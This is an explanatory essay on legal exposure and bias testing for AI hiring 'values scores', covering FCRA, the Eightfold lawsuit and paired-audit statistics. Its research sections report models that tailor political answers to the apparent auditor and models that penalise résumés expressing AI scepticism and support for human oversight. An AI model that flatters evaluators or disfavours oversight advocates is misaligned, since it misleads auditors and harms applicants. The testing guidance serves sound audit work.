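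Most other states with general privacy laws require consent before a company processes data revealing religious beliefs. Colorado's rules come closest to the present problem, giving the example of using location data to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim. Maryland forbids the sale of data revealing religious beliefs, even with consent. But these laws generally don't cover people acting as employees or job applicants, and most don't list political opinion as sensitive. A Colorado employer may therefore be exempt when it scores an applicant, even though the broker that recorded her phone's location at the mosque needed her consent.

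### Three sources of data for a values score

The riskiest option is for the logistics company to buy audience segments and match them to its applicants' email addresses. The company would need evidence that each person had agreed to this use, and an app that asks for location access to find discounts is unlikely to have mentioned job applications. The FTC brought its three cases against brokers, not employers that bought from them, but the unfairness test could apply to a buyer too. Losing a job is a substantial injury, and an applicant cannot avoid it if she does not know the data exists.

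Buying the data would also hurt the company in a discrimination case. An invoice for a list of people who attend synagogue every week would make it hard to claim that nobody at the company suspected an applicant's religion.

If the company instead has a model infer beliefs from public posts, the FTC Act is a smaller concern, at least in Ferguson's view. The main risk is a religious discrimination claim under Title VII. In California, the applicant may also be able to ask to see the inference. Excluding the posts from the model's input would reduce both risks.

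A vendor that uses only what applicants submit avoids most of the privacy problems, because an applicant who writes an essay for a job expects the employer to read it. But if the vendor kept the essay, inferred her religion from it and sold the result to other companies, it would be using her information for a purpose she knew nothing about, as Gravy allegedly did with data from the cash-back app. A score based on properly obtained data can also be unlawful. The Sabbath observer supplied her essay willingly, but she can still challenge the points she lost for what it said.

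## Values scores as consumer reports

Most people who fail a values score never find out that it exists. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 could change that, because it requires employers to give applicants a copy of certain reports before rejecting them. The Act has always covered more than debt. Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, recount how the Act's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described a company with files on 45 million people. The files recorded their drinking, their adultery and their "general reputation, habits and morals", mostly learned from neighbours. A vendor that grades people's online posts for integrity collects similar material more cheaply.

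### What the definition requires

A consumer report is a communication from a "consumer reporting agency" that bears on a person's credit standing or on "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". It must also be used, or meant to be used, in deciding whether the person is eligible for a job, credit, insurance or a few other things, such as a tenancy. An agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply such reports to third parties.

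A values score easily meets the requirement about character, because 14 points out of 20 for honesty is information about someone's character whichever job she wants. A vendor might reply that its score describes the match between a person and a job. Eightfold, the hiring-software firm that clients of Sagafi and colleagues are suing, says this of its own product. That may fairly describe a comparison of skills, but an honesty score is still information about character.

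The eligibility requirement is also easy to meet, because the score need only be one factor in evaluating someone for employment, promotion or retention. Telling customers to treat the score as advice does not change this, and neither does a disclaimer that contradicts the vendor's marketing. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold profiles to recruiters without following the Act, even though its terms of service said it was not a consumer reporting agency.

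Lawyers mostly argue about whether the vendor is an agency. That depends on who collects the information and who runs the model.

### Who gathers the data and who runs the model

If the logistics company pays a vendor to find applicants' posts, grade them together with the essays, and send back a score, the vendor is very probably a consumer reporting agency. In 2011 FTC staff treated Social Intelligence, a firm that searched social media on behalf of employers, as one. Having a model grade the findings should make no difference.

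The law is much less certain if the company collects everything itself and the vendor only scores what it receives. The applicant can argue that grading an essay counts as "evaluating" it. The vendor can cite *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. A couple had trouble refinancing their home after software that Fannie Mae licensed to lenders wrongly showed a past foreclosure. The court reasoned that the lenders were the ones using the software to assemble and evaluate information. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) similarly suggests that courts may see little difference between an employer's internal scoring and a vendor's tool that runs mostly on the employer's data.

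A vendor that interviews applicants itself has another defence. The Act excludes reports that contain only information about the reporter's own dealings with the person. In *Hodge v. Texaco* (1992), the Fifth Circuit applied this exclusion to a laboratory that had reported the result of a worker's drug test. A vendor could argue that it likewise tests a sample the applicant provides. The defence fails once the vendor adds information from another source, such as the applicant's LinkedIn profile.

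If the logistics company runs the model on its own computers, no third party reports on anyone and the Act does not apply. The running example began this way, with the company gathering the posts itself, so the Sabbath observer would have no right under the Act to see her score. This result is strange because the company learns as much about her as a vendor would have.

| | Vendor gathers outside data | Vendor scores only what the employer supplies | Employer runs the model itself |
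|---|---|---|---|
| Does a third party assemble or evaluate the information? | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Does the score bear on character? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the employer use it to decide eligibility? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a consumer report? | Very probably | Uncertain | No |

An employer might also ask a general-purpose chatbot to search the web for an applicant and grade what it finds. In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026) says courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. He argues that a model responds only when somebody activates it, so the customer, not the developer, produces the report. That argument would also exempt credit bureaus, which issue a report only when a lender asks for one. A better argument for the chatbot's developer is that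 it does not run the service to supply reports on people. It would lose that argument if it started selling a candidate-research feature to recruiters.

### What the applicant would receive

Suppose the logistics company does use a vendor that gathers posts, and the Sabbath observer scores 59. If the score is a consumer report, she should receive the following.

| When | What she receives | Who provides it |
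|---|---|---|
| Before the company obtains the report | A separate notice that it will do so, and a request for her permission | The company |
| Before it rejects her | A copy of the report and a summary of her rights | The company |
| After it rejects her | The vendor's name and contact details, and notice that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors | The company |
| When she asks for her file | The information in it, the sources, and who recently received a report | The vendor |
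| After she disputes something | The result of a new investigation, usually within 30 days | The vendor |

The notice must be in a separate document, so a sentence in the application form is not enough. Before supplying a report, the vendor must also have the company certify that it will follow these steps and won't use the report to break equal-employment law. A vendor that sells a faith score to an ordinary hardware shop could hardly believe that certification.

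Applicants must receive a copy of the report before they are rejected, which is difficult when a company rejects people automatically. In *Goode v. LexisNexis* (2012), a federal judge in Pennsylvania let applicants sue over a service that had labelled them "non-competitive" for retail jobs before they saw their reports. By that reasoning, software that discards everyone who scores below 60 may make the adverse decision as soon as it calculates the score. The logistics company would need to hold the failing applications and send the copies before rejecting anyone. The Act does not fix a waiting period, but employers commonly allow about five business days.

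Some drivers get less protection. For certain jobs covered by federal or state transport-safety rules, an employer that has dealt with an applicant only online or by phone may reject her and then notify her within three business days. A parcel company should check which of its jobs this exception covers.

The Act also generally bars a vendor from reporting adverse information more than seven years old, other than criminal convictions, unless the job pays $75,000 or more. If a vendor marked down a 27-year-old driver for something she posted at 17, she could argue that the report should not have included the post.

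She might still not learn why she got 59. The company has to pass on only the report it received, which may contain nothing but the total. She can then ask the vendor for her file, but the Act does not require an agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors" in response. Congress had credit scores in mind, but a vendor could say that a values score is also a predictor, because it predicts how someone will behave at work. She would then see the posts and the essay but perhaps not the 3 points for availability. An employer that wants its decisions to be open to checking should require the vendor, by contract, to include the points and reasons in the report.

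### What "inaccurate" could mean

A consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". Some mistakes in a values score are factual, such as grading a namesake's posts or adding up the points wrongly. The credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay $100 million after a coding error in 2022 led it to send lenders wrong credit scores for three weeks, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Equifax had argued that it could reasonably read the accuracy duty as not covering credit scores, but Duane Morris reports that the judge let the claim proceed. The duty may therefore cover values scores as well as the raw data behind them.

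A model can also misread what somebody wrote. If the applicant's essay rules out working Saturdays and the report describes her as unwilling to work weekends, she can prove the error by quoting her essay. She could do the same if she had quoted a slogan to criticise it and the model treated it as her own opinion.

She would find it much harder to dispute the grade itself, because no record shows whether she deserves 8 or 14 points for "respect". In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), the Second Circuit held that information is inaccurate under the Act only if the error is objectively and readily verifiable, and a disagreement about someone's respectfulness would fail that test. Her best reply is that courts also treat misleading information as inaccurate. If the same essay scores 59 on Monday and 63 on Tuesday, reporting 59 to a company with a cut-off of 60 gives a false impression of precision.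 A vendor that had never rerun its model on the same essay would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

The Sabbath observer's report may be completely accurate, in which case correcting errors will not help her. She does keep the Sabbath, and she can't work on Saturdays.

Bussing, in *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't*, thinks the Act's rights are weak for nearly everyone, because an employer may stick to its decision even after a correction and an applicant can almost never prove that an error caused her rejection. Bussing is right about both, but she places the chance to correct the report after the rejection, when the Act requires it before. She also leaves out that the report can be evidence for other claims. If it shows 3 points out of 20 for availability and quotes the applicant's sentence about the Sabbath, the applicant learns why she failed while she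 still has time to file a religious discrimination charge.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

The main test of whether AI hiring scores are consumer reports began on 20 January 2026, when Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft, PayPal and Starbucks. PayPal did not interview Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. Microsoft sent Bhaumik an automated rejection two days after she applied for a job in responsible AI. The plaintiffs allege only that Eightfold compiled reports on them without following the Act, and do not claim that its software was biased.

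Eightfold's "match score" runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Sagafi and colleagues reconstruct how it is calculated from a post by one of the company's engineers. A language model first compares the job description with the applicant's résumé. The software then calculates features such as overlap in skills, career progression, and resemblance to the hiring manager and to successful employees. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, turns these features into the score. The plaintiffs say the score also reflects "culture fit", and Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

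The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's privacy policy to support their claim that the company takes professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow and draws inferences about applicants' attitudes and predispositions. They allege only "upon information and belief" that it used their social media profiles, locations and browsing activity, which means they suspect this but don't yet have proof. Eightfold told reporters that it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

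After the case moved to federal court, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued in its April motion that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the Act does not cover software that analyses what applicants provide. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company added in July that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports. On 1 October Mills still described the question as undecided.

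*Zabriskie* is Eightfold's best precedent, and it binds the federal court hearing the case. *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015) also helps Eightfold, because a judge of the same court dismissed a suit over a LinkedIn feature that found possible references for job candidates, partly on the ground that members had given LinkedIn the information in order to publish it. But lenders gave Fannie Mae the borrowers' information, and LinkedIn's members chose to post theirs. If Eightfold adds outside data to an application and ranks people with it, it does more than either company did. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to accept plausible factual allegations, so the privacy policy may matter more at this stage than Eightfold's denials.

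A win for Eightfold might not help a vendor of values scores much. If Eightfold wins because it uses only data that employers and applicants supply, a vendor that searches applicants' posts would still be exposed to liability. Such a vendor would also find it harder to argue that its product assesses skills.

### What the CFPB withdrew

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which helps enforce the Act, briefly supported the plaintiffs' reading. In October 2024 it published a circular on "background dossiers" and algorithmic scores for workers. Under the circular, a vendor could count as an agency if it used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the report, including its other customers or public sources. It could also count if it collected people's data to train a scoring model. The training provision is very broad, since most language models have learned from public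 text about real people, and a court might well reject it.

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule to bring more data brokers under the Act. Brokers often forbid buyers to use their data for hiring, then argue that they never expected such use. The proposal would have covered a broker whenever a buyer used the data to decide someone's eligibility, whatever the broker had expected. It would also have covered most sales of data about income, debts and credit history. A list of churchgoers would not have been covered automatically, but it would have been if an employer had used it to screen applicants.

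The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025. The proposal never took effect, so withdrawing it did not change brokers' duties. The circular was only the agency's interpretation, and National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that rescinding guidance does not change the statute. The statute's definition of a consumer report still covers information about character, and applicants can still sue. However, the CFPB is now less likely to help them enforce the law, and they can no longer cite the circular as official guidance.

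The withdrawal may matter most for damages. An applicant who can't prove a financial loss can recover between $100 and $1,000, but only for a wilful violation. If the logistics company had its vendor score 1,000 applicants without the required notice, those damages would total between $100,000 and $1 million. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that wilful violations include reckless ones, but that a company isn't reckless if it follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of the Act. The Court took into account that no agency had given authoritative guidance against the company's reading. Sagafi and colleagues rely on the circular to show that Eightfold should have known better, but the applications they describe in detail date from July and December 2025, after the CFPB had withdrawn it.

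Applicants in federal court must also show a concrete injury, and appeals courts disagree about what counts. In *Long v. SEPTA* (2018), a Philadelphia transit agency had rejected applicants over drug convictions without giving them copies of their reports. The Third Circuit let them sue over the missing copies, even though the reports were accurate. In *Dutta v. State Farm* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that an applicant could not sue because seeing his report earlier would not have changed the outcome. The Third Circuit's rule would be better for the Sabbath observer, but even under *Dutta* she could argue that an earlier copy would have let her offer to work Sundays.

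Kistler and Bhaumik are also suing under California's statute, which allows $10,000 to someone who sues individually, even without proof of loss, but not to members of a class. A Californian with a good case may therefore recover more by suing alone. Under the federal Act, she must sue within two years of discovering a violation and within five years of the violation itself.

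## Testing a language model for religious and political bias

An applicant who obtains her score and the points behind it still can't tell whether the model marked her down for her religion. A tester can get better evidence from a paired test, which uses hundreds or thousands of pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair differ in only one signal, such as a religious affiliation. If the model ignores the signal, each version should beat the other about equally often.

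Economists have long used the method on human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. Models are much cheaper to test than employers. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of using GPT-4o at about $10.50 per 1,000 assessments. At that price, a single run of 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 assessments, would have cost about $42.

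### Choosing the signal

Suppose a tester wants to know how the logistics company's model treats religion. She takes a batch of realistic driver applications and makes two copies of each. To one copy she adds a line listing the applicant as treasurer of a campus ministry, and to the other a line listing the applicant as treasurer of a film society. The name, work history, essay and layout stay the same.

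The two lines must imply the same skills, so both should give the same office, number of members and budget. If the tester compared the ministry with a blank space, the applicant might gain points for having managed money, which has nothing to do with religion. A film society has associations of its own, so it is safer to use a dozen religious groups and a dozen neutral clubs in many combinations. People who don't know the purpose of the test can rate how much skill each line shows before the tester gives the lines to the model.

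A political test needs groups from the left and right that match in the same way, such as College Democrats and College Republicans, or a gun-control group and a gun-rights group. They should also seem equally extreme, because if a mainstream conservative group is compared with a radical left-wing one, a bias against radicals could look like a bias against the left. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated political statements from Austria with randomly assigned party labels. A Green label made the ratings more positive and a Freedom Party label made them more negative, but labels for the two centrist parties had no effect. The tester should also include a neutral club, or she won't be able to tell a penalty for one side from a bonus for the other.

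For the Sabbath observer, the tester would need three versions of the essay. In the first, the applicant does not work on Saturdays because she keeps the Sabbath. In the second, she does not work on Saturdays because she coaches a children's football team. The third does not mention Saturdays. If the Sabbath version lost points and the football version did not, that would show the model was reacting to religion and not just to availability.

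### Separating religion from ethnicity and party

A tester can't isolate the effect of religion by changing a name from Emily to Fatima, because the name also signals ethnicity. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models described people, the religion they assigned varied with the race that a name suggested.

Activities can have the same problem. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. The 18 models they tested generally favoured the details associated with Chinese and white men. Some details for Malay applicants combined volunteering at a mosque with speaking Malay, so the experiment can't show whether the models reacted to Islam. The models identified ethnicity almost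 perfectly, mostly from the languages.

A tester can separate religious bias from ethnic bias by varying religion and ethnicity independently. The tester gives some applicants an Arab name and others an English one, then creates versions of each application that list membership in a Muslim group, a Christian group or a film society. Every combination is realistic, since Arab Christians and white Muslims both exist. If the Muslim group lowers the score by a similar amount under both kinds of name, ethnicity does not explain the result. If it lowers the score only under Arab names, the combination matters, and a real applicant might have claims of both religious and national origin discrimination.

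Religion also overlaps with politics. A model might predict that a member of a campus ministry votes Republican and deduct points. The employer could argue that it had penalised political opinion, which Title VII allows. That argument seems weak, because a religious affiliation would still have caused the lower score. A tester can still prepare for the argument by including ministries known for liberal causes, such as one that campaigns for refugees.

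### Running the test

The tester should use the vendor's complete prompt, including the employer's values statement, and record the exact model version, its settings, the cut-off and the date. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) provide a good example. They instructed the models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no", used the same wording throughout, and published the instructions.

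The test should also copy the way the product makes decisions, scoring applicants one at a time if the product does, and running every pair in both orders if the product compares them. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people for promotions, loans and other benefits, and most models tended to choose whoever was listed first. Rozado also describes earlier research in which models chose women's résumés more often in direct comparisons but gave men's and women's résumés nearly equal ratings when scoring them individually. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a recent audit of hiring, lending and medical triage found that the effects of ties and order were comparable in size to the demographic effects it was designed to measure.

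A model may score the same application differently on different days, even at settings meant to prevent this. The tester should therefore run each version several times and use the average score or the majority result. Counting five runs of one pair as five pairs would overstate the evidence. Pairs built from the same job posting are not fully independent either. Gao and colleagues used four pairs per posting and adjusted their margins of error accordingly.

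It also helps to run placebo pairs, which differ only in which neutral club they mention, to measure how often irrelevant wording changes the outcome. Without them, a tester who saw the ministry line change 7% of results would not know whether that was unusual. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote the résumés of 102 invented candidates without changing the facts, for example by adding redundant phrases or the clutter left by file conversion. Depending on the model, these changes altered 28.5% to 45.6% of decisions about which of two candidates was better. The study tested only small models that anyone can download, and a large commercial model may be more consistent.

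The number of pairs depends on how small a gap the tester wants to be able to find:

pairs needed ≈ 10.5 × s ÷ g²

Here s is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different results, and g is the gap in pass rates. The formula gives a 90% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The tester can estimate s from a pilot run of a few hundred pairs. If s is 7.5% and she wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, she needs 10.5 × 0.075 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,970 pairs. Detecting a gap of 1 point would take four times as many.

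The tester should write down the main comparison before starting. Somebody who tests twenty religious groups and reports only the worst result will usually find what looks like bias, even in an unbiased model.

### A worked result

Suppose the test of 2,000 pairs produces these results.

| | Religious version passes | Religious version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version passes | 800 | 95 |
| Neutral version fails | 55 | 1,050 |

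The neutral version passes 895 times (44.75%) and the religious version 855 times (42.75%), a gap of 2 percentage points. For every 50 religious applicants, about one more would fail than if all 50 had mentioned a film society.

McNemar's test, the standard one for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 150 pairs in which the two versions got different results:

(95 − 55)² ÷ (95 + 55) = 1,600 ÷ 150 = 10.7

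If the religious line made no difference, these 150 pairs should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 95 to 55 would happen by chance about once in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.001). Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, giving 10.1 and the same conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

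Comparing each application with its own twin removes the variation due to applicants' qualifications, which accounts for most of the variation between applications. An analyst who instead treated the results as two unrelated groups of 2,000 applications would get a p-value of about 0.2 and conclude that there was no good evidence of a difference.

The impact ratio is 42.75 ÷ 44.75, or 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. To fail it, the religious version would have had to pass fewer than 716 times, a gap of about 9 points. The four-fifths rule is meant to catch large differences between groups' outcomes, but the paired test can reveal any difference in how the model treats the same application. This result therefore suggests disparate treatment, even though the disparity is too small to fail the usual check for disparate impact.

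Conversely, replacing the ministry with a film society would not reveal how the availability value affects Sabbath observers, so an auditor needs both kinds of test.

### Experiments on religion and politics

There is very little published evidence about religion in AI hiring. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes the closest design, in which a model scores a CV from 1 to 5 and a single phrase identifies the candidate as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The abstract reports that Muslims did worse, but the paper later states that its numerical results are placeholders, so a lawyer cannot rely on them as evidence.

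Mohammad and Sheikh's main measure is also flawed because it averages the size of the difference within each pair regardless of direction, and random variation alone would make that average greater than zero. A tester should average the differences with their plus and minus signs, which they also propose to do.

Outside hiring, *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) studied financial advice. When the client and adviser had the same stated religion, models produced religiously biased advice in 24 of 27 scenarios. When only the adviser's religion was stated, it influenced the advice in 21 of 27. Models evidently bring religion into decisions without being asked to. But tailoring advice to a client's presumed faith is very different from rejecting a job applicant, so the experiment provides little evidence about who would get a job.

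The evidence on party affiliation comes from models that are now several generations out of date, so it is no guide to what a current model would do. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) added a sentence to résumés about volunteering proudly for the Democratic or Republican Party. They asked three models whether each résumé suited a job category. An early version of Claude favoured Democrats. GPT-3.5 did so only for teaching jobs, where suitable résumés passed about 30 percentage points more often with the Democratic sentence. Google's Bard showed no such preference. The researchers used a statistical test that ignores the pairing of the résumés, so they could have missed smaller gaps.

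When Veldanda and colleagues had the models summarise the résumés first and then judge the summaries, the political gap was no longer statistically significant. Some summaries left out the candidate's party, but the gap seemed to shrink even where they mentioned it. A vendor might try this remedy but would have to test it again on its own system.

The experiment closest to values scoring tested for bias based on attitudes to AI rather than religious or partisan views. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés in four versions. One expressed trust in AI, one described using it pragmatically, one did not mention it, and one expressed scepticism, emphasising verification and human oversight. Seven models compared the versions in both orders, and all seven preferred every other version to the sceptical one. With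 Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, the pragmatic version's win rate against the sceptical version was 72 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the preference for résumés mentioning AI may reflect a fair judgement about skill. It is harder to explain the penalty for sceptics that way, because they also claimed to be familiar with AI. The models often described the less sceptical candidates as more "efficient" or "strategic". A model that marked candidates down for their politics could similarly describe them as less professional, and a manager reading that would have no reason to object. In comparisons between different candidates, differences in qualifications mattered more than attitude to AI.

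### What the evidence on race and gender adds

Researchers have studied racial and gender bias far more than religious and political bias. The studies of race and gender show that the direction of a bias can differ between models, but they cannot establish how a model treats Baptists or socialists.

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, giving each one 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment had found among human employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed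 no significant gap in 2026.

With fourteen models, one or two might look biased by chance. After Gao and colleagues corrected for this, two of the smaller gaps were no longer significant, but the overall pattern remained. They also turned off the hidden reasoning that the newest OpenAI models can do before answering, so products that leave it on could behave differently.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent. The study included Arab applicants but did not test religion.

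The male and female versions also contained different adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", so Keita and colleagues ran a further test on 300 résumés to separate the effect of the adjectives from that of the names, titles and pronouns. Both contributed to the gap, and where the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of it. A religious test that changed both an applicant's affiliation and the tone of the essay would leave it similarly unclear which change caused a difference in the results.

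Keita and colleagues also asked four models to identify the group that each version was meant to represent. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time. A tester should also check whether the model can identify a religion from the signals used, because a finding of no bias means little if it can't.

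Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for Eightfold, compared impact ratios for their company's product and general-purpose models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates with jobs. The product's lowest ratio by race was 0.957, while those of the general-purpose models ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. Eightfold has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also can't show whether any model treated equally qualified people differently, because the candidates had different careers.

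### Inferring belief from ordinary text

A language model may be able to infer a person's beliefs from text that doesn't state them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked models to guess whether users of Reddit and Debate.org were Republicans or Democrats. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, on which random guessing would get about 0.5 in this task and perfect guessing would get 1. GPT-4o scored 0.799 using only Reddit comments about subjects other than politics, and 0.742 using Debate.org arguments about religion. Text about sport, music and fashion was much less revealing, though references to Taylor Swift or Tesla helped.

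The number of texts makes a large difference. From a single text, GPT-4o scored only about 0.62 to 0.65. The logistics company's model could probably infer little about most applicants' politics from a short essay about work alone, but it could infer much more from several years of posts. The task was also easier than real screening because every user in the experiment was a known partisan of one side or the other, whereas many applicants are neither.

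Models can also represent party differences internally without being asked to guess. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam examined a model's internal calculations as it processed 190,491 tweets by sitting American politicians. A single direction in those calculations ranked a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Politicians' tweets are unusually partisan, so applicants' writing would be harder to sort. Tam also found that strengthening or suppressing this direction changed what the model wrote.

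Neither study shows that a hiring model deducts points for the politics it infers. A tester could check this by collecting real posts by people whose party is known, removing any explicit politics, and having the vendor's system score them. However, such posts differ in much more than party, so this would be weaker evidence than a paired test. A better test would swap individual cultural references within the same essay, such as a country singer for an indie band, and check whether the score changes.

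### How a test can mislead

The most common mistake is to test the underlying model instead of the vendor's product. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates between groups reached 12 percentage points. Keita and colleagues note that these differences favoured Black and female candidates. A values statement is a description of a company's culture, so a test that leaves it out and finds no bias is poor evidence that the finished product is unbiased.

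Testers can also make the signal too obvious, so a good test includes both obvious and subtle signals. Developers train models to be careful about race and religion, and a sentence like "I am a proud Muslim" may prompt that caution when a mention of Friday prayers would not. In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or gender, but large gaps by pregnancy status and political affiliation in some of the same models. They suspected that developers had dealt with the most obvious traits first.

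A language model's answers to a political test can depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. All six leaned left by default. When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had much less effect. When asked to identify the likely questioner, the models usually named a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

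To show that its scorer is politically neutral, a vendor therefore has to test how the system grades applicants with the logistics company's values statement in place. That statement might suggest a conservative or a progressive employer, and the model might shift its grades toward what that employer would prefer, so giving the model a questionnaire isn't enough.

Even a good result goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. The direction of racial bias in OpenAI's models changed within about a year, and a vendor can replace a model overnight without telling its customers. An employer should repeat the test after every change to the model, prompt or values statement. It should also keep the old configuration where it can, because a rejected applicant may need to test the version that scored her.

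### What a court could infer

If the worked result came from the logistics company's own system, with the prompt and model version it used when it rejected real applicants, a court could reasonably infer that the religious lines lowered the pass rate, because the tester changed nothing else. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between real Christians and everyone else, because those groups differ in many other ways.

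The court could not infer from the test alone that anyone at the company wanted this to happen, so the applicant would still need the argument from *Johnson Controls*.

The test is also weak evidence about any one rejection. In 95 pairs, only the neutral version passed. If chance is equally likely to favor either version, it would account for about 55 of these, and the religious line would explain the other 40, or 42%. Because that is less than half, an applicant could not use these figures to show that religion had probably made the difference, even if she knew that her application would have passed in a single run without the line.

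She would do better to have her own application scored many times, with and without the religious line. The average scores might help her too. If the line lowered the score of nearly every application by a point or two, religion played a part even in rejections that would have happened anyway. That could be enough to establish a violation under Title VII's motivating-factor rule, though perhaps not to win damages.

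A group of applicants could argue that the company had a pattern of discrimination. Under *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), they would have to show that discrimination was the company's standard operating procedure, and the company would then have to justify the individual rejections. The company would reply that a line that changes about one result in 50 is hardly standard procedure. The applicants would answer that the same software scored everybody, which is a much stronger argument if most scores fell slightly than if a few fell sharply.

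A finding of no bias can be even weaker evidence. With only 300 pairs, a test would miss a true gap of 2 points about three times in four, so a vendor that relies on such a test should have to disclose the confidence interval. Finding no bias against campus ministries also does not rule out bias against Sabbath observers or women who wear headscarves.

Before a jury hears the test results, a federal judge has to decide under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the expert used reliable methods. That is much easier to show if the tester can produce the original plan, every prompt and every output, including outputs that don't support the claim. The invented applicants cannot sue, so the case needs a real plaintiff. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the Seventh Circuit let two Black women sue under Title VII although they had applied for jobs only as testers.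 Other courts may not agree, so a rejected applicant who wanted the job is a safer plaintiff.

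## Who can demand an audit, and how to check an "aligned to our values" claim

To rerun the logistics company's scorer, a tester needs the prompt, the values statement and the exact model version, all of which the company or its vendor has. No general American law gives a rejected applicant a right to an audit. But investigators and courts can make a company hand over the records, and some states and cities require employers to test their tools, tell applicants about them or keep records.

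### Who can get the records

The EEOC can usually get evidence about a scoring system earliest. After someone files a charge, Title VII gives its investigators access to any evidence relevant to the charge, and the agency can subpoena it. A commissioner can also file a charge, which helps when people rejected because of a score don't know it exists. In *EEOC v. Shell Oil* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that relevance covers almost anything that might shed light on the allegations.

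The EEOC can subpoena vendors too. In *EEOC v. Kronos* (2010), a supermarket in West Virginia had rejected a woman with hearing and speech impairments after she scored poorly on a personality test that Kronos supplied. The Third Circuit let the agency demand material about the test that went well beyond her own application. It refused the agency's request for material about race because her charge concerned disability. An applicant who suspects she was scored on her values therefore has good reason to mention religion in her charge.

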